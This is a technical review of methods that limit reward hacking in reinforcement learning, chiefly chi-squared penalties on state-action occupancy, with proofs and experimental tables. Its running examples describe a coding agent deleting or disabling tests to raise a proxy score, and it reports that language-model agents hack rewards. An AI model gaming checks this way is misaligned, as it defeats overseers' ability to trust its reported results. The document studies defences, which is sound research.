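$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2\big(\mu_\pi\,\big\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big)}\Big).$$

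The proof follows the quantity $E = \tilde Z - rZ$, the part of the proxy that a linear prediction from the true reward leaves unexplained. Under the base policy, $E$ has mean zero, because both rewards do, and its variance is $1 + r^2 - 2r\cdot r = 1-r^2$. Since its mean under the base policy is zero, its mean under the learned policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[E] = \sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big)E = \sum_{s,a}\Big(\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\,E\Big)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}}\right).$$

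By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here the squares of the first factor sum to the variance of $E$, which is $1-r^2$, and the squares of the second sum to the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$. Hence $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[E] \le \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Since $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[E] = \tilde g - rg$, solving for $g$ gives the theorem.

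Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy reward by 0.9 standard deviations. Then $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward has risen by at least $(0.9-0.6)/0.8 = 0.375$ standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, this lower bound is $(0.9-1.2)/0.8 = -0.375$, so the agent may have become worse than the base policy. The bound is zero at a divergence of 2.25.

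Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation:

$$g \;\ge\; r\,\tilde g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2\big(\mu_\pi\,\big\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big)-\tilde g^2}.$$

In the example, the exact version improves the two limits to 0.46 and −0.35. Both versions pass zero at a divergence of 2.25, and some algebra shows that they always change sign at the same divergence, $\tilde g^2/(1-r^2)$. The exact version therefore guarantees a larger improvement where the limit is positive, but it does not show that any additional policy is at least as good as the base policy.

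Maximising the first limit is the same as maximising the occupancy-penalised objective of Laidlaw and colleagues with $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This gives $\lambda$ a meaning, but the developer needs to know the correlation $r$ and can't calculate it directly because the true reward is hidden. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $r$. They trained with several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. With a human model, a developer could instead estimate $r$ by having experts carefully assess a fresh sample of the base policy's work and comparing their verdicts with the model's scores. An error in $r$ can change the guarantee substantially. If the correlation in the example were really 0.6, the guaranteed gain at a divergence of 1 would be 0.17 standard deviations instead of 0.375.

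### Why chi-squared restrains rare states

Both divergences are averages over the state-action pairs that the learned policy visits. KL averages the log of the density ratio, and chi-squared averages the ratio minus one. A pair that the learned policy visits 100 times as often as the base policy does counts as 4.6 in the KL average and 99 in the chi-squared average. A pair visited 10,000 times as often counts as 9.2 and 9,999.

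The theorem needs this steep growth because it assumes only that the variance of $E$ under the base policy is known, and a small variance is compatible with a very large error in a rare state. Suppose $E$ is 1,000 in a state that takes up a millionth of the base policy's time and close to zero elsewhere, so its variance is about 1. If training raises the state's share to a thousandth, the average error rises by 1, the KL divergence is 0.006 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 1. Now suppose the state is a hundred times rarer, the error is ten times larger, and training raises the state's share to one in 10,000. The average error again rises by 1 and chi-squared is still about 1, but KL falls to 0.0008 nats. As with heavy-tailed scores, a limit on KL alone cannot bound the average error.

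The chi-squared divergence can also stay small when the learned policy stops visiting some of the base policy's states. If the base policy divides its time equally between two states and the learned policy stays in one of them, the divergence is only 1. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about penalties on actions, where the policy may concentrate on a single action if the old policy took it often enough. The KL divergence that Schulman and colleagues use, which has the old policy first, is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old policy sometimes took. Chi-squared's smaller penalty makes sense for a human model, since an agent doesn't produce unfamiliar outcomes just by abandoning familiar ones.

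### Why an average over actions gives no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on the per-step average of action divergence cannot give a guarantee of this kind. Their result covers every f-divergence, even if the designer applies an increasing function, such as a square root, to the average. For each such penalty and each correlation below 1, they construct an environment in which some policy gets a better penalised score than the base policy but earns less true reward.

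The environment has four states. They could be the following for a coding agent, if the correlation is 0.8 and the discount factor is close to 1.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Time, base policy | Time, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work going well | +1 | +1 | 45% | 45% |
| Routine work going badly | −1 | −1 | 45% | 45% |
| Disputed work, tests intact | +1 | −1 | 5% | 3.3% |
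| Disputed work, tests deleted | −1 | +1 | 5% | 6.7% |

The agent's actions matter only in the third state, where it can delete the tests and so move permanently to the fourth. The base policy does this with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and the learned policy with probability $2(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma = 0.999$, training raises this probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. The proxy reward rises by 0.033 and the true reward falls by the same amount.

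For small $1-\gamma$, the KL divergence of one such decision is

$$2(1-\gamma)\ln 2 + \big(1-2(1-\gamma)\big)\ln\frac{1-2(1-\gamma)}{1-(1-\gamma)} \;\approx\; (2\ln 2-1)(1-\gamma) \;\approx\; 0.386\,(1-\gamma).$$

The agent faces the decision 3.3% of the time, so the average divergence is about $0.033\times 0.386\,(1-\gamma)$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the divergence goes to zero, but the gain in proxy reward stays at 0.033. For any fixed coefficient, doubling the deletion rate is therefore worthwhile for the agent if the horizon is long enough.

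If the designer instead penalises the discounted sum, which is the average divided by $1-\gamma$, the factor $1-\gamma$ cancels. Doubling the rate then incurs a penalty of $0.0129\lambda$ for a gain of 0.033. With any coefficient above $1/(2\ln2-1)$, or about 2.6, the penalty exceeds the gain at every horizon. The table gives the coefficients at which the gain and penalty are equal. These coefficients do not depend on the correlation.

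| Discount factor | KL of one decision (nats) | Coefficient on the average | Coefficient on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0039 | 254 | 2.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.00039 | 2,584 | 2.6 |

This comparison assumes that the score's scale doesn't change as tasks get longer, as with a single rating of a final report. If the designer instead sums a reward from every step, the total reward grows with the horizon as fast as the total divergence, and the problem returns.

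Even with the sum, a coefficient of 2.6 prevents only the doubling. A small increase in the deletion rate raises the proxy reward in proportion to the increase, but raises KL in proportion to its square, so a small enough increase always adds more reward than penalty. At a coefficient of 2.6, the best policy deletes the tests about 1.4 times as often as the base policy and loses about half as much true reward as before. The penalty on visited states can also prevent small increases, because the square root of chi-squared grows in proportion to the change. Moving a share $\delta$ of the agent's time from intact to deleted tests raises the proxy reward by $2\delta$ and, with the theorem's coefficient of 0.6, raises the penalty by $3.8\delta$, so the agent does better to leave the deletion rate unchanged.

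A designer could take the square root of the summed KL instead. Suppose the error $E$ never exceeds $B$ in size in any state, and let $K$ be the discounted sum of the action divergences. Because the KL divergence between occupancy measures is at most $K$, Pinsker's inequality limits the average error to $B\sqrt{2K}$, and

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\big(\tilde g - B\sqrt{2K}\big).$$

So the impossibility result applies to averaging, but not to every penalty computed from action probabilities. The chi-squared guarantee still rests on a weaker assumption, because it requires only the size of the error over the base policy's own behaviour. People can check that error, whereas $B$ must hold even in states nobody has seen.

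### Training with the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates the occupancy ratios with a second network called a *discriminator*. Each round of training has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and the base policy for the same number of episodes.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy each state-action pair came from.
3. Use its output to estimate the density ratios, and lower the reward wherever the ratio is high.
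4. Improve the policy on the adjusted rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

The second step works because of what a perfect classifier would output. Given equal numbers of samples, the probability that a pair $(s,a)$ came from the learned policy is $\mu_\pi/(\mu_\pi+\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}})$. The log odds are then the log of the density ratio. ORPO trains the discriminator's output $\hat d$ towards these log odds by minimising

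$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-\hat d(s,a)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\big[\log(1+e^{\hat d(s,a)})\big].$$

Averaging $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the learned policy's samples gives an estimate $\widehat{\chi^2}$ of the divergence. The adjusted reward is

$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\,\big(e^{\hat d(s,a)}-1\big).$$

The second term is the rate at which the penalty rises as the agent spends more time at $(s,a)$, up to a constant that is the same for all pairs.

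The agent's base policy spends 9% of its discounted time with a test disabled, and its trained policy spends 18%. The density ratio of the trained policy to the base policy is 2 when the test is disabled and 0.90 when it is intact, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.099. With a standardised proxy and $\lambda = 0.6$, ORPO subtracts 1.9 from the reward while the test is disabled and adds 0.19 while it is intact. The agent therefore gains from disabling the test more often only if the human model scores the disabled state at least 2.1 standard deviations higher than the intact one.

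With two states, this threshold is $\lambda/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of time the base policy spends in the state. The threshold does not depend on how far the policy has already moved. If the base policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time in the state, the threshold is 60 standard deviations. A KL penalty on the same occupancy has no threshold. It subtracts $\lambda\hat d$, which starts at zero when the two policies agree, so the agent always gains by exploiting an overrated state at least a little.

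### Errors in the estimated ratios

The penalty depends on the discriminator's accuracy. In the blood-glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with the correct log ratios, and the two matched well. But the chi-squared penalty exponentiates that output, so modest errors can become huge. To keep training stable, the researchers had to limit the size of the adjustment to the reward and discard the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating $\chi^2$.

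Limiting the adjustment weakens the penalty where it should be strongest, because a high enough score then outweighs it in even the rarest state. Discarding extreme values lowers $\widehat{\chi^2}$, which increases the adjustment to the reward. But if a developer used the same estimate in the theorem, the guarantee would look better than it is. For example, if the agent spends 0.5% of its time in a state it visits 10,000 times as often as the base policy does, that state alone adds 50 to the true divergence, and the trimmed estimate may omit it.

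Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO gave the discriminator too few training updates in each round, so it underestimated how unusual some states were. Training the discriminator more made the agent spend much less time in states that the base policy had not visited. They also prove that the average error in the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, down to a floor. Halving the error therefore takes at least sixteen times as much data. The average is over the base policy's states, so errors in states that policy rarely visits have little effect on it.

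Estimation is hardest when the policies have moved far apart. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates the problem using two overlapping bell curves. If, by chance, every sample from one lies to the left of every sample from the other, a classifier can separate them perfectly, and training pushes its estimated log ratios towards infinity even though the correct ones are finite. More data helps very slowly; in a simple test in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

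Newer estimators use intermediate distributions between the two being compared, and *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) reports better accuracy on widely separated distributions. But *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) says its method may be inaccurate when the two distributions do not overlap. It recommends plotting the estimated log ratios, since extreme values are a sign of this problem. ORPO's users could make the same check. A penalty that works keeps the policies close together, which makes the ratios easier to estimate. Once the policies are far apart, however, the penalty depends on the least reliable estimates.

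### States and harms that the samples miss

If the base policy never visits a state, the density ratio there is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that does visit it. Liu and colleagues point out that no method could do better from the correlation alone, because the correlation doesn't restrict the true reward in such states, so that reward could be arbitrarily bad. In practice, the discriminator outputs a finite number based on similar states in its training data. In the epidemic and glucose simulators, Liu and colleagues found no states outside the base policy's range, and the discriminator's outputs stayed small for every policy, but they could not rule out that the discriminator had missed rare events.

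It also cannot learn from an event that never appears in its samples. If a harm is absent from 1,000 independent episodes, its probability could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, since $0.997^{1000}$ is about 0.05. Suppose the trained agent causes the harm in 0.3% of episodes and the base policy in one in a million, and that each such episode spends nearly all its time in the harmful state. This adds about 9 to the chi-squared divergence. A developer who estimated a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 would believe that true reward rose by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With the correct divergence of 10, the lower bound is −1.25 standard deviations.

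More episodes would help, but the number needed grows as the harm becomes rarer. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 at the same confidence takes about 300,000 episodes without the harm occurring. For a coding agent that works for hours on each task, that would be very expensive.

### Good policies without a guarantee

Even with perfect estimates, the guarantee misses some improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where the lower limit is zero or negative for every policy, even though at least one policy earns more proxy reward and more true reward than the base policy without visiting any new states.

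For a correlation of 0.5, the example reduces to three equally common situations under the base policy. The coding agent finds a bug and repairs it, finds a bug and works around it, or has no choice to make. Training makes the agent repair every bug it finds.

| Situation | Base policy | Trained policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Alternative true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the bug | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
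| Works around the bug | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Has no choice | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The true reward rises by 0.82 standard deviations, but the theorem guarantees only that it has not fallen by more than 0.60. The reward in the last column also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, yet repairing every bug would lower it by 0.41 standard deviations, the exact worst case in the formula of Liu and colleagues. A developer who knows only the correlation cannot tell which of these rewards is the true one, so no theorem based on the correlation alone could guarantee an improvement.

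More knowledge about the true reward can rule out alternative rewards. Liu and colleagues propose a version of their method for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration, with unknown, non-negative weights. Training then has to guard only against rewards of that form. If the developer in the example knew that a repair is never worse than a workaround, the alternative reward would be ruled out. But the assumption can be wrong. When Liu and colleagues tested their policies on features that had been missing during training, the policies trained with this assumption lost much of their advantage.

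## Do penalties on visited states do better in experiments?

A penalty on visited states can help even where no theorem guarantees it. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five tasks.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Imitates a standard model of human driving | Average speed of all cars | Short commutes |
| Pandemic | Imitates lockdown rules, some from real governments | Leaves out political cost | Includes political cost |
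| Glucose | Imitates a standard insulin controller | Puts the price of insulin first | Low risk to the patient's health |
| Chatbot | 1.4-billion-parameter model tuned on example answers | Reward model with 70 million parameters | Reward model with 8 billion parameters |
| Tomato gridworld | Trained on the true reward, then made to act randomly 10% of the time | Watered tomatoes, plus a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered | Watered tomatoes |

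Only the chatbot's proxy is a learned human model. The other four are formulas, so most of this evidence concerns hand-written scores.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried each penalty with 7 to 14 coefficients and trained five agents with different random seeds for each coefficient. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) at each penalty's best coefficient.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
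|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
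| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalising state-action occupancy beat penalising actions in all four simulators, for either divergence, but the margins varied widely. In the glucose simulator, the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and agents trained on the true reward, while the action penalties closed none of it. In the traffic simulator, the chi-squared penalty closed 73% of the gap when applied to actions and 84% when applied to state-action occupancy. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalty closed only 21%.

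Penalising states alone worked best in the pandemic task. But in the traffic task, the state-only chi-squared penalty did much worse than the action penalty and hardly better than the base policy. The theorem doesn't cover a state-only penalty unless the rewards are independent of the action. Liu and colleagues list acceleration among the features of the traffic reward, which may explain the poor result.

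ORPO replaces the usual KL penalty on actions with a chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy, and these results help separate the effects of the two changes. In the glucose simulator, almost all the gain comes from penalising occupancy instead of actions. Making that change while keeping KL raises the score from −73.4 to −48.9, and switching to chi-squared adds only 1.3. In the gridworld, the choice of divergence matters more. The best state-action KL score in the full results is 7.32 (the main table lists 6.86, from a larger coefficient), and chi-squared raises it to 9.17. Switching an action penalty to chi-squared made almost no difference in any simulator.

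The gridworld was also a favourable test because its base policy was close to an excellent one: it was a well-trained agent with some random actions added. Agents with the chi-squared occupancy penalty beat those trained on the true reward, so the last row of the table is not an upper limit for the gridworld.

The two kinds of penalty are the same for single replies, so the chatbot test compares only the chi-squared and KL divergences. Chi-squared scored slightly higher than KL and was more reliable. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' replies with the base model's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons. The KL runs won between 12% and 54%, because one of them hacked the reward model. Chi-squared beat the base policy at five of nine penalty coefficients, and KL at two. The "true" reward in this task is also a learned model, and Laidlaw and colleagues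 found that agents could hack it too with enough optimisation.

### Slightly too little insulin

The glucose task shows most clearly how an action penalty can miss a harmful change. The proxy gives higher reward for cheaper treatment, so training makes the agent give slightly less insulin at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues plot a policy whose doses are distributed much like the base policy's, but its patients typically have glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

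Suppose for simplicity that the doses are independent and normally distributed, and that training lowers the average dose by a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions of a single dose is then $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$ nats. Over 1,000 doses, the total falls by 100 standard deviations of a single dose. Random variation partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the total is only $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ times that of a single dose. The total has therefore fallen by about 3.16 of its own standard deviations. The KL divergence between its old and new distributions is $(100/\sqrt{1000})^2/2 = 5$ nats, exactly the sum of the 1,000 single-dose divergences.

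Averaging over steps hides this change but doesn't fully explain why the action penalty failed. The discount factor was fixed at 0.99, so a larger coefficient could have made up for the averaging. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 coefficients for action KL, the largest 20,000 times the smallest, and none beat the base policy. A better controller also has to change its doses, and an action penalty strong enough to prevent the harmful drift probably prevents the useful changes too.

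Very strong penalties on visited states failed too. At the largest coefficients, the state-action penalties scored −113 with chi-squared and −119 with KL, well below the base policy's −72.6. An exact penalty that strong should have kept the agent close to the base policy, so the training procedure must have gone wrong, perhaps because of errors in the discriminator.

### Choosing the coefficient without the true reward

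Laidlaw and colleagues chose each best coefficient by its true reward, which a developer would not have. Their full results allow a fairer comparison. Suppose the developer assumes a correlation of 0.87 between proxy and true reward in every task. The theorem then sets $\lambda$ to half the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. With that coefficient, the chi-squared penalties gave these results:

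| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | −1.29 | −12.29 | −85.6 | 6.19 |
| State | −2.18 | −10.78 | −54.3 | 8.64 |
| State-action | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 | 8.61 |

The state-action penalty keeps its advantage in glucose and the gridworld but loses it in traffic and the pandemic. The rule comes from the occupancy theorem and may not suit an action penalty. Even so, in glucose and the gridworld, action penalties did not score close to state-action penalties at any coefficient that Laidlaw and colleagues tried.

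In three of the four simulators, the best coefficient for state-action chi-squared was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation. The theorem gives a coefficient that low only for a correlation of 0.98. The agents hacked the reward when the penalty was much weaker. At a twentieth of the standard deviation, the glucose score was −93.3, below the base policy's, and the traffic score was −54.4, almost as bad as with no penalty. A developer could therefore lose far more by setting the coefficient too low than by setting it too high, at least in traffic.

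A method can also have a respectable median even if some of its runs failed. State-only KL's median in traffic is −1.34, but the standard deviation across its five runs is 22.6. One run at about −58, the level of the unpenalised agents, would produce this spread. Other settings seem to matter less. Raising or lowering the limit on the discriminator's adjustment tenfold hardly changed the results.

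### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues train the agent directly on their exact worst case for a correlation $r$, instead of on ORPO's looser bound. In the theorem's standardised units, the worst reward for a policy $\pi$ can be written as

$$R^*(s,a) = r\,\tilde Z(s,a) \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{\rho(s,a)-1-\tilde g\,\tilde Z(s,a)}{\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde g^2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the density ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}$, $\tilde Z$ the standardised proxy and $\tilde g$ the policy's gain in proxy reward. An agent that gains proxy reward must visit high-scoring states more often, and the term $\tilde g\tilde Z$ allows for that. The formula penalises only the extra visits that the proxy doesn't account for. Like ORPO, the *max-min* algorithm estimates the ratios with a discriminator, but it then updates the policy to do better on this reward.

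Liu and colleagues also reran ORPO on the same five tasks. Their base policies score differently from the earlier ones, so the true rewards below are comparable only within this table. The worst cases are in standard deviations of reward under the base policy and exclude states that the base policy never visited.

| Task | True reward: base | ORPO | Max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
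| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Neither method is clearly better on the true reward. ORPO earns more in three tasks, but in the pandemic task it scores below the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's discriminator for longer, ORPO's score rose to −11.1 in the pandemic task and −48.3 in the glucose task. Better estimates of the density ratios therefore explain nearly all of max-min's advantage in those two tasks. But longer training lowered ORPO's true reward in the traffic and gridworld tasks.

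Max-min has the better worst case in every task, by a very large margin in traffic and the pandemic, but all its worst cases are negative. The base policy's worst case is zero, because every reward in the set is standardised to average zero under that policy. An agent that kept the base policy would therefore have beaten all the trained agents on the measure that max-min training is meant to maximise. In traffic and the pandemic, training did not come close to maximising the worst case, and the gains in true reward came without a guarantee.

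One version of max-min is designed for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Its worst cases among such rewards were positive, at 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. It also earned the highest true reward in the pandemic, −9.9. When the worst cases were computed with the true reward's features, some of which were absent from training, they fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic, compared with −0.83 and −2.65 for ORPO.

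The developer still has to choose $r$, and most choices gave poor results. Liu and colleagues trained max-min agents in each of the four simulators with nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9. The agents earned more true reward than the base policy in only 13 of the 36 cases. ORPO, with the coefficients the theorem gives for the same values of $r$, did so in 15.

None of those 15 successes was in the tomato gridworld, where ORPO scored below 1 at all nine coefficients tested, from 0.021 to 0.05. Laidlaw and colleagues report scores of 8.6 at a coefficient of 0.025 and 8.0 at 0.05. A difference between the two implementations may explain the discrepancy, but until someone finds it, ORPO's reported success in the gridworld deserves less weight than the glucose result, which both teams obtained.

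### When no coefficient can work

Even with perfect training, a penalty is of limited use if it ranks a cheating policy above a good one. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked this ranking in four gridworlds. In one, the agent should push a box upwards but can collect a spurious bonus by pushing it down. They trained three agents in each gridworld. The *frozen* agent learned in a version where cheating was impossible and served as the base policy. The *hacking* agent learned from the observed reward, and the *oracle* agent learned from the true reward.

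Let $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_O$ be the three agents' observed rewards, and let $D_H$ and $D_O$ be the divergences of the hacking agent's and the oracle's occupancy from the frozen agent's. A coefficient ranks the oracle first if

$$J_O-\lambda D_O > J_F \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_O-\lambda D_O > J_H-\lambda D_H.$$

Usually the hacking agent has the higher observed reward. If it has also moved further from the frozen agent, rearranging gives

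$$\frac{J_H-J_O}{D_H-D_O} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}.$$

The penalty has to be strong enough to make cheating unattractive but weak enough to leave the oracle ahead of the frozen agent. (The paper's appendix prints the lower limit as an upper one, apparently by mistake. The printed version would be easier to satisfy whenever $J_H > J_O > J_F$, so the mistake is unlikely to explain the many failures below.) Some algebra shows that such a $\lambda$ exists exactly when

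$$\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O} \;>\; \frac{J_H-J_F}{D_H}.$$

So the good policy must gain more observed reward per unit of divergence than the cheating one. Suppose a human model gives the base coding agent's reports an average of 5 points, a careful agent's 6 and a cheating agent's 8. If the careful agent's divergence is 0.5 and the cheating agent's is 1, their gains per unit are 2 and 3, and the careful agent can't score highest of the three with any penalty coefficient. If the cheating agent's divergence is instead 2, its gain per unit falls to 1.5, and the careful agent scores highest with any coefficient between 1.33 and 2.

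Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten random seeds. They tested two kinds of randomised agent, because the result depends on how often each agent visits unusual states. Softmax agents choose actions with higher estimated value more often, while ε-greedy agents take the action with the highest estimated value except for a random choice 5% of the time. The table gives the share of seeds for which at least one coefficient ranks the oracle first.

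| Agents | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | Square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

For softmax agents, no coefficient worked in three of the four gridworlds. For ε-greedy agents, the share never exceeded 60%. Even where a working coefficient exists for each seed, it may differ between seeds.

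Opryshko and colleagues ranked fixed policies but did not train any agent with the penalty. Training might have found a fourth policy that improves on the frozen agent without cheating, even if it falls short of the oracle. That would be useful, and it is roughly what the penalty achieved in the pandemic task. But a coefficient that ranks the oracle first among three policies might rank a cheating policy outside those three even higher.

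The condition on gains per unit of divergence also helps explain why the penalty did so well in the gridworld of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their base policy was close to an excellent policy, so improving on it required little divergence. The frozen agents had learned in a different version of the world, and the oracle's behaviour could be much further from theirs. Penalising divergence from a base policy is most useful when that policy needs only small corrections.

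Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, address the case where no good base policy exists. In their method, people compare pairs of trajectories, one from the current agent and one from a reference policy, and their preferences are used to learn a correction to the proxy reward. On a set of reward-hacking tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from preferences alone.

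Opryshko and colleagues' method also lets the agent move away from its starting policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how its behaviour would change, and it discards the experience if its current reward model scores the new behaviour lower. The method performed about as well as the oracle in all four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. In Tomato Watering, though, it needed a model of the world that could distinguish watered tomatoes from ones that only appeared watered. The occupancy penalty did not have this information.

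They also fitted a reward model to data that contained no cheating, froze it and trained the agent on its scores. This method is much simpler and resembles training on a frozen human model without any penalty. The agent matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, one of the other two, the agent's true performance collapsed because the frozen model was wrong about states that mattered. Whether an agent needs a penalty therefore depends on how well the model's training data cover the states the agent can reach.

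### Language-model agents

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of a state or outcome penalty on language-model agents, though such agents do hack their rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a standard set of safety gridworlds into text and had language models play them without telling them the goal. In the tomato task, GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on the observed reward but 3.4 on the true reward. Training smaller models directly on the observed reward widened this gap. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration, finer credit for individual actions and a bonus for randomness did not solve the problem.

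Longer conversations don't prevent hacking of a learned reward model either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scored every reply in a conversation with a simulated user, and training maximised the average score. The trained model exploited some of the same weaknesses in the reward model as in single replies, such as high scores for asking several questions in a row. The remedy was to penalise particular tricks as they appeared, without limiting how far whole conversations could drift from those of the base policy.

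The text gridworlds would be an easy place to start testing an occupancy penalty. They have few enough states that a researcher could count visits directly, without a discriminator. This would show whether the penalty itself works before estimating it for a real coding agent.

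## Should the penalty act directly on what the human model reads?

An occupancy penalty applies to the whole state of the environment, including files and processes that never affect the human model's score. A developer who only needs the score to stay accurate could use an input penalty instead, which doesn't restrict the rest of the agent's behaviour.

### How far can the human model's error grow?

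Let $D(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the human model's training data. Let $e(x)$ be the human model's score for $x$ minus the score that a careful person would give after reading $x$. Multiplying and dividing by $D(x)$, and then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_x D(x)\,\frac{P_\pi(x)}{D(x)}\,e(x) \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{P_\pi(x)^2}{D(x)}}\;\sqrt{\sum_x D(x)\,e(x)^2} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2\big(P_\pi\,\big\|\,D\big)}.$$

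Here $\varepsilon$ is the human model's root-mean-square error on inputs like its training data. A developer should measure it on fresh examples, since the model may have memorised the ones it was trained on.

Training raised the share of one agent's episodes that end without the test suite from 9.5% to 86.5%. Suppose that the human model's input shows only whether the tests still exist, that its training data came from the base policy, and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chi-squared divergence of this outcome is 6.9, so the human model's average error after the agent's training is at most $0.1\times\sqrt{7.9}$, or about 0.28. If the agent's average score is 0.9, careful people would give it at least 0.62 on average. If the human model reads the whole trajectory instead and has the same $\varepsilon$, the divergence is 9.1 and the limit rises to 0.32.

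The error reaches this limit when the error on each input is proportional to the density ratio, which here means an error of 0.32 when the tests are missing and almost none when they are intact. That pattern is plausible for a human model trained on few cases of missing tests.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the same bound for language models trained on human feedback, where the input is a prompt and a reply. They call the factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ the coverage coefficient. The bound limits the gap between a policy's penalised scores under the learned and true rewards. The KL penalty is the same in both scores, so it cancels. They note that $\varepsilon$ usually can't be estimated from pairwise preferences. A developer would need some absolute ratings to estimate it.

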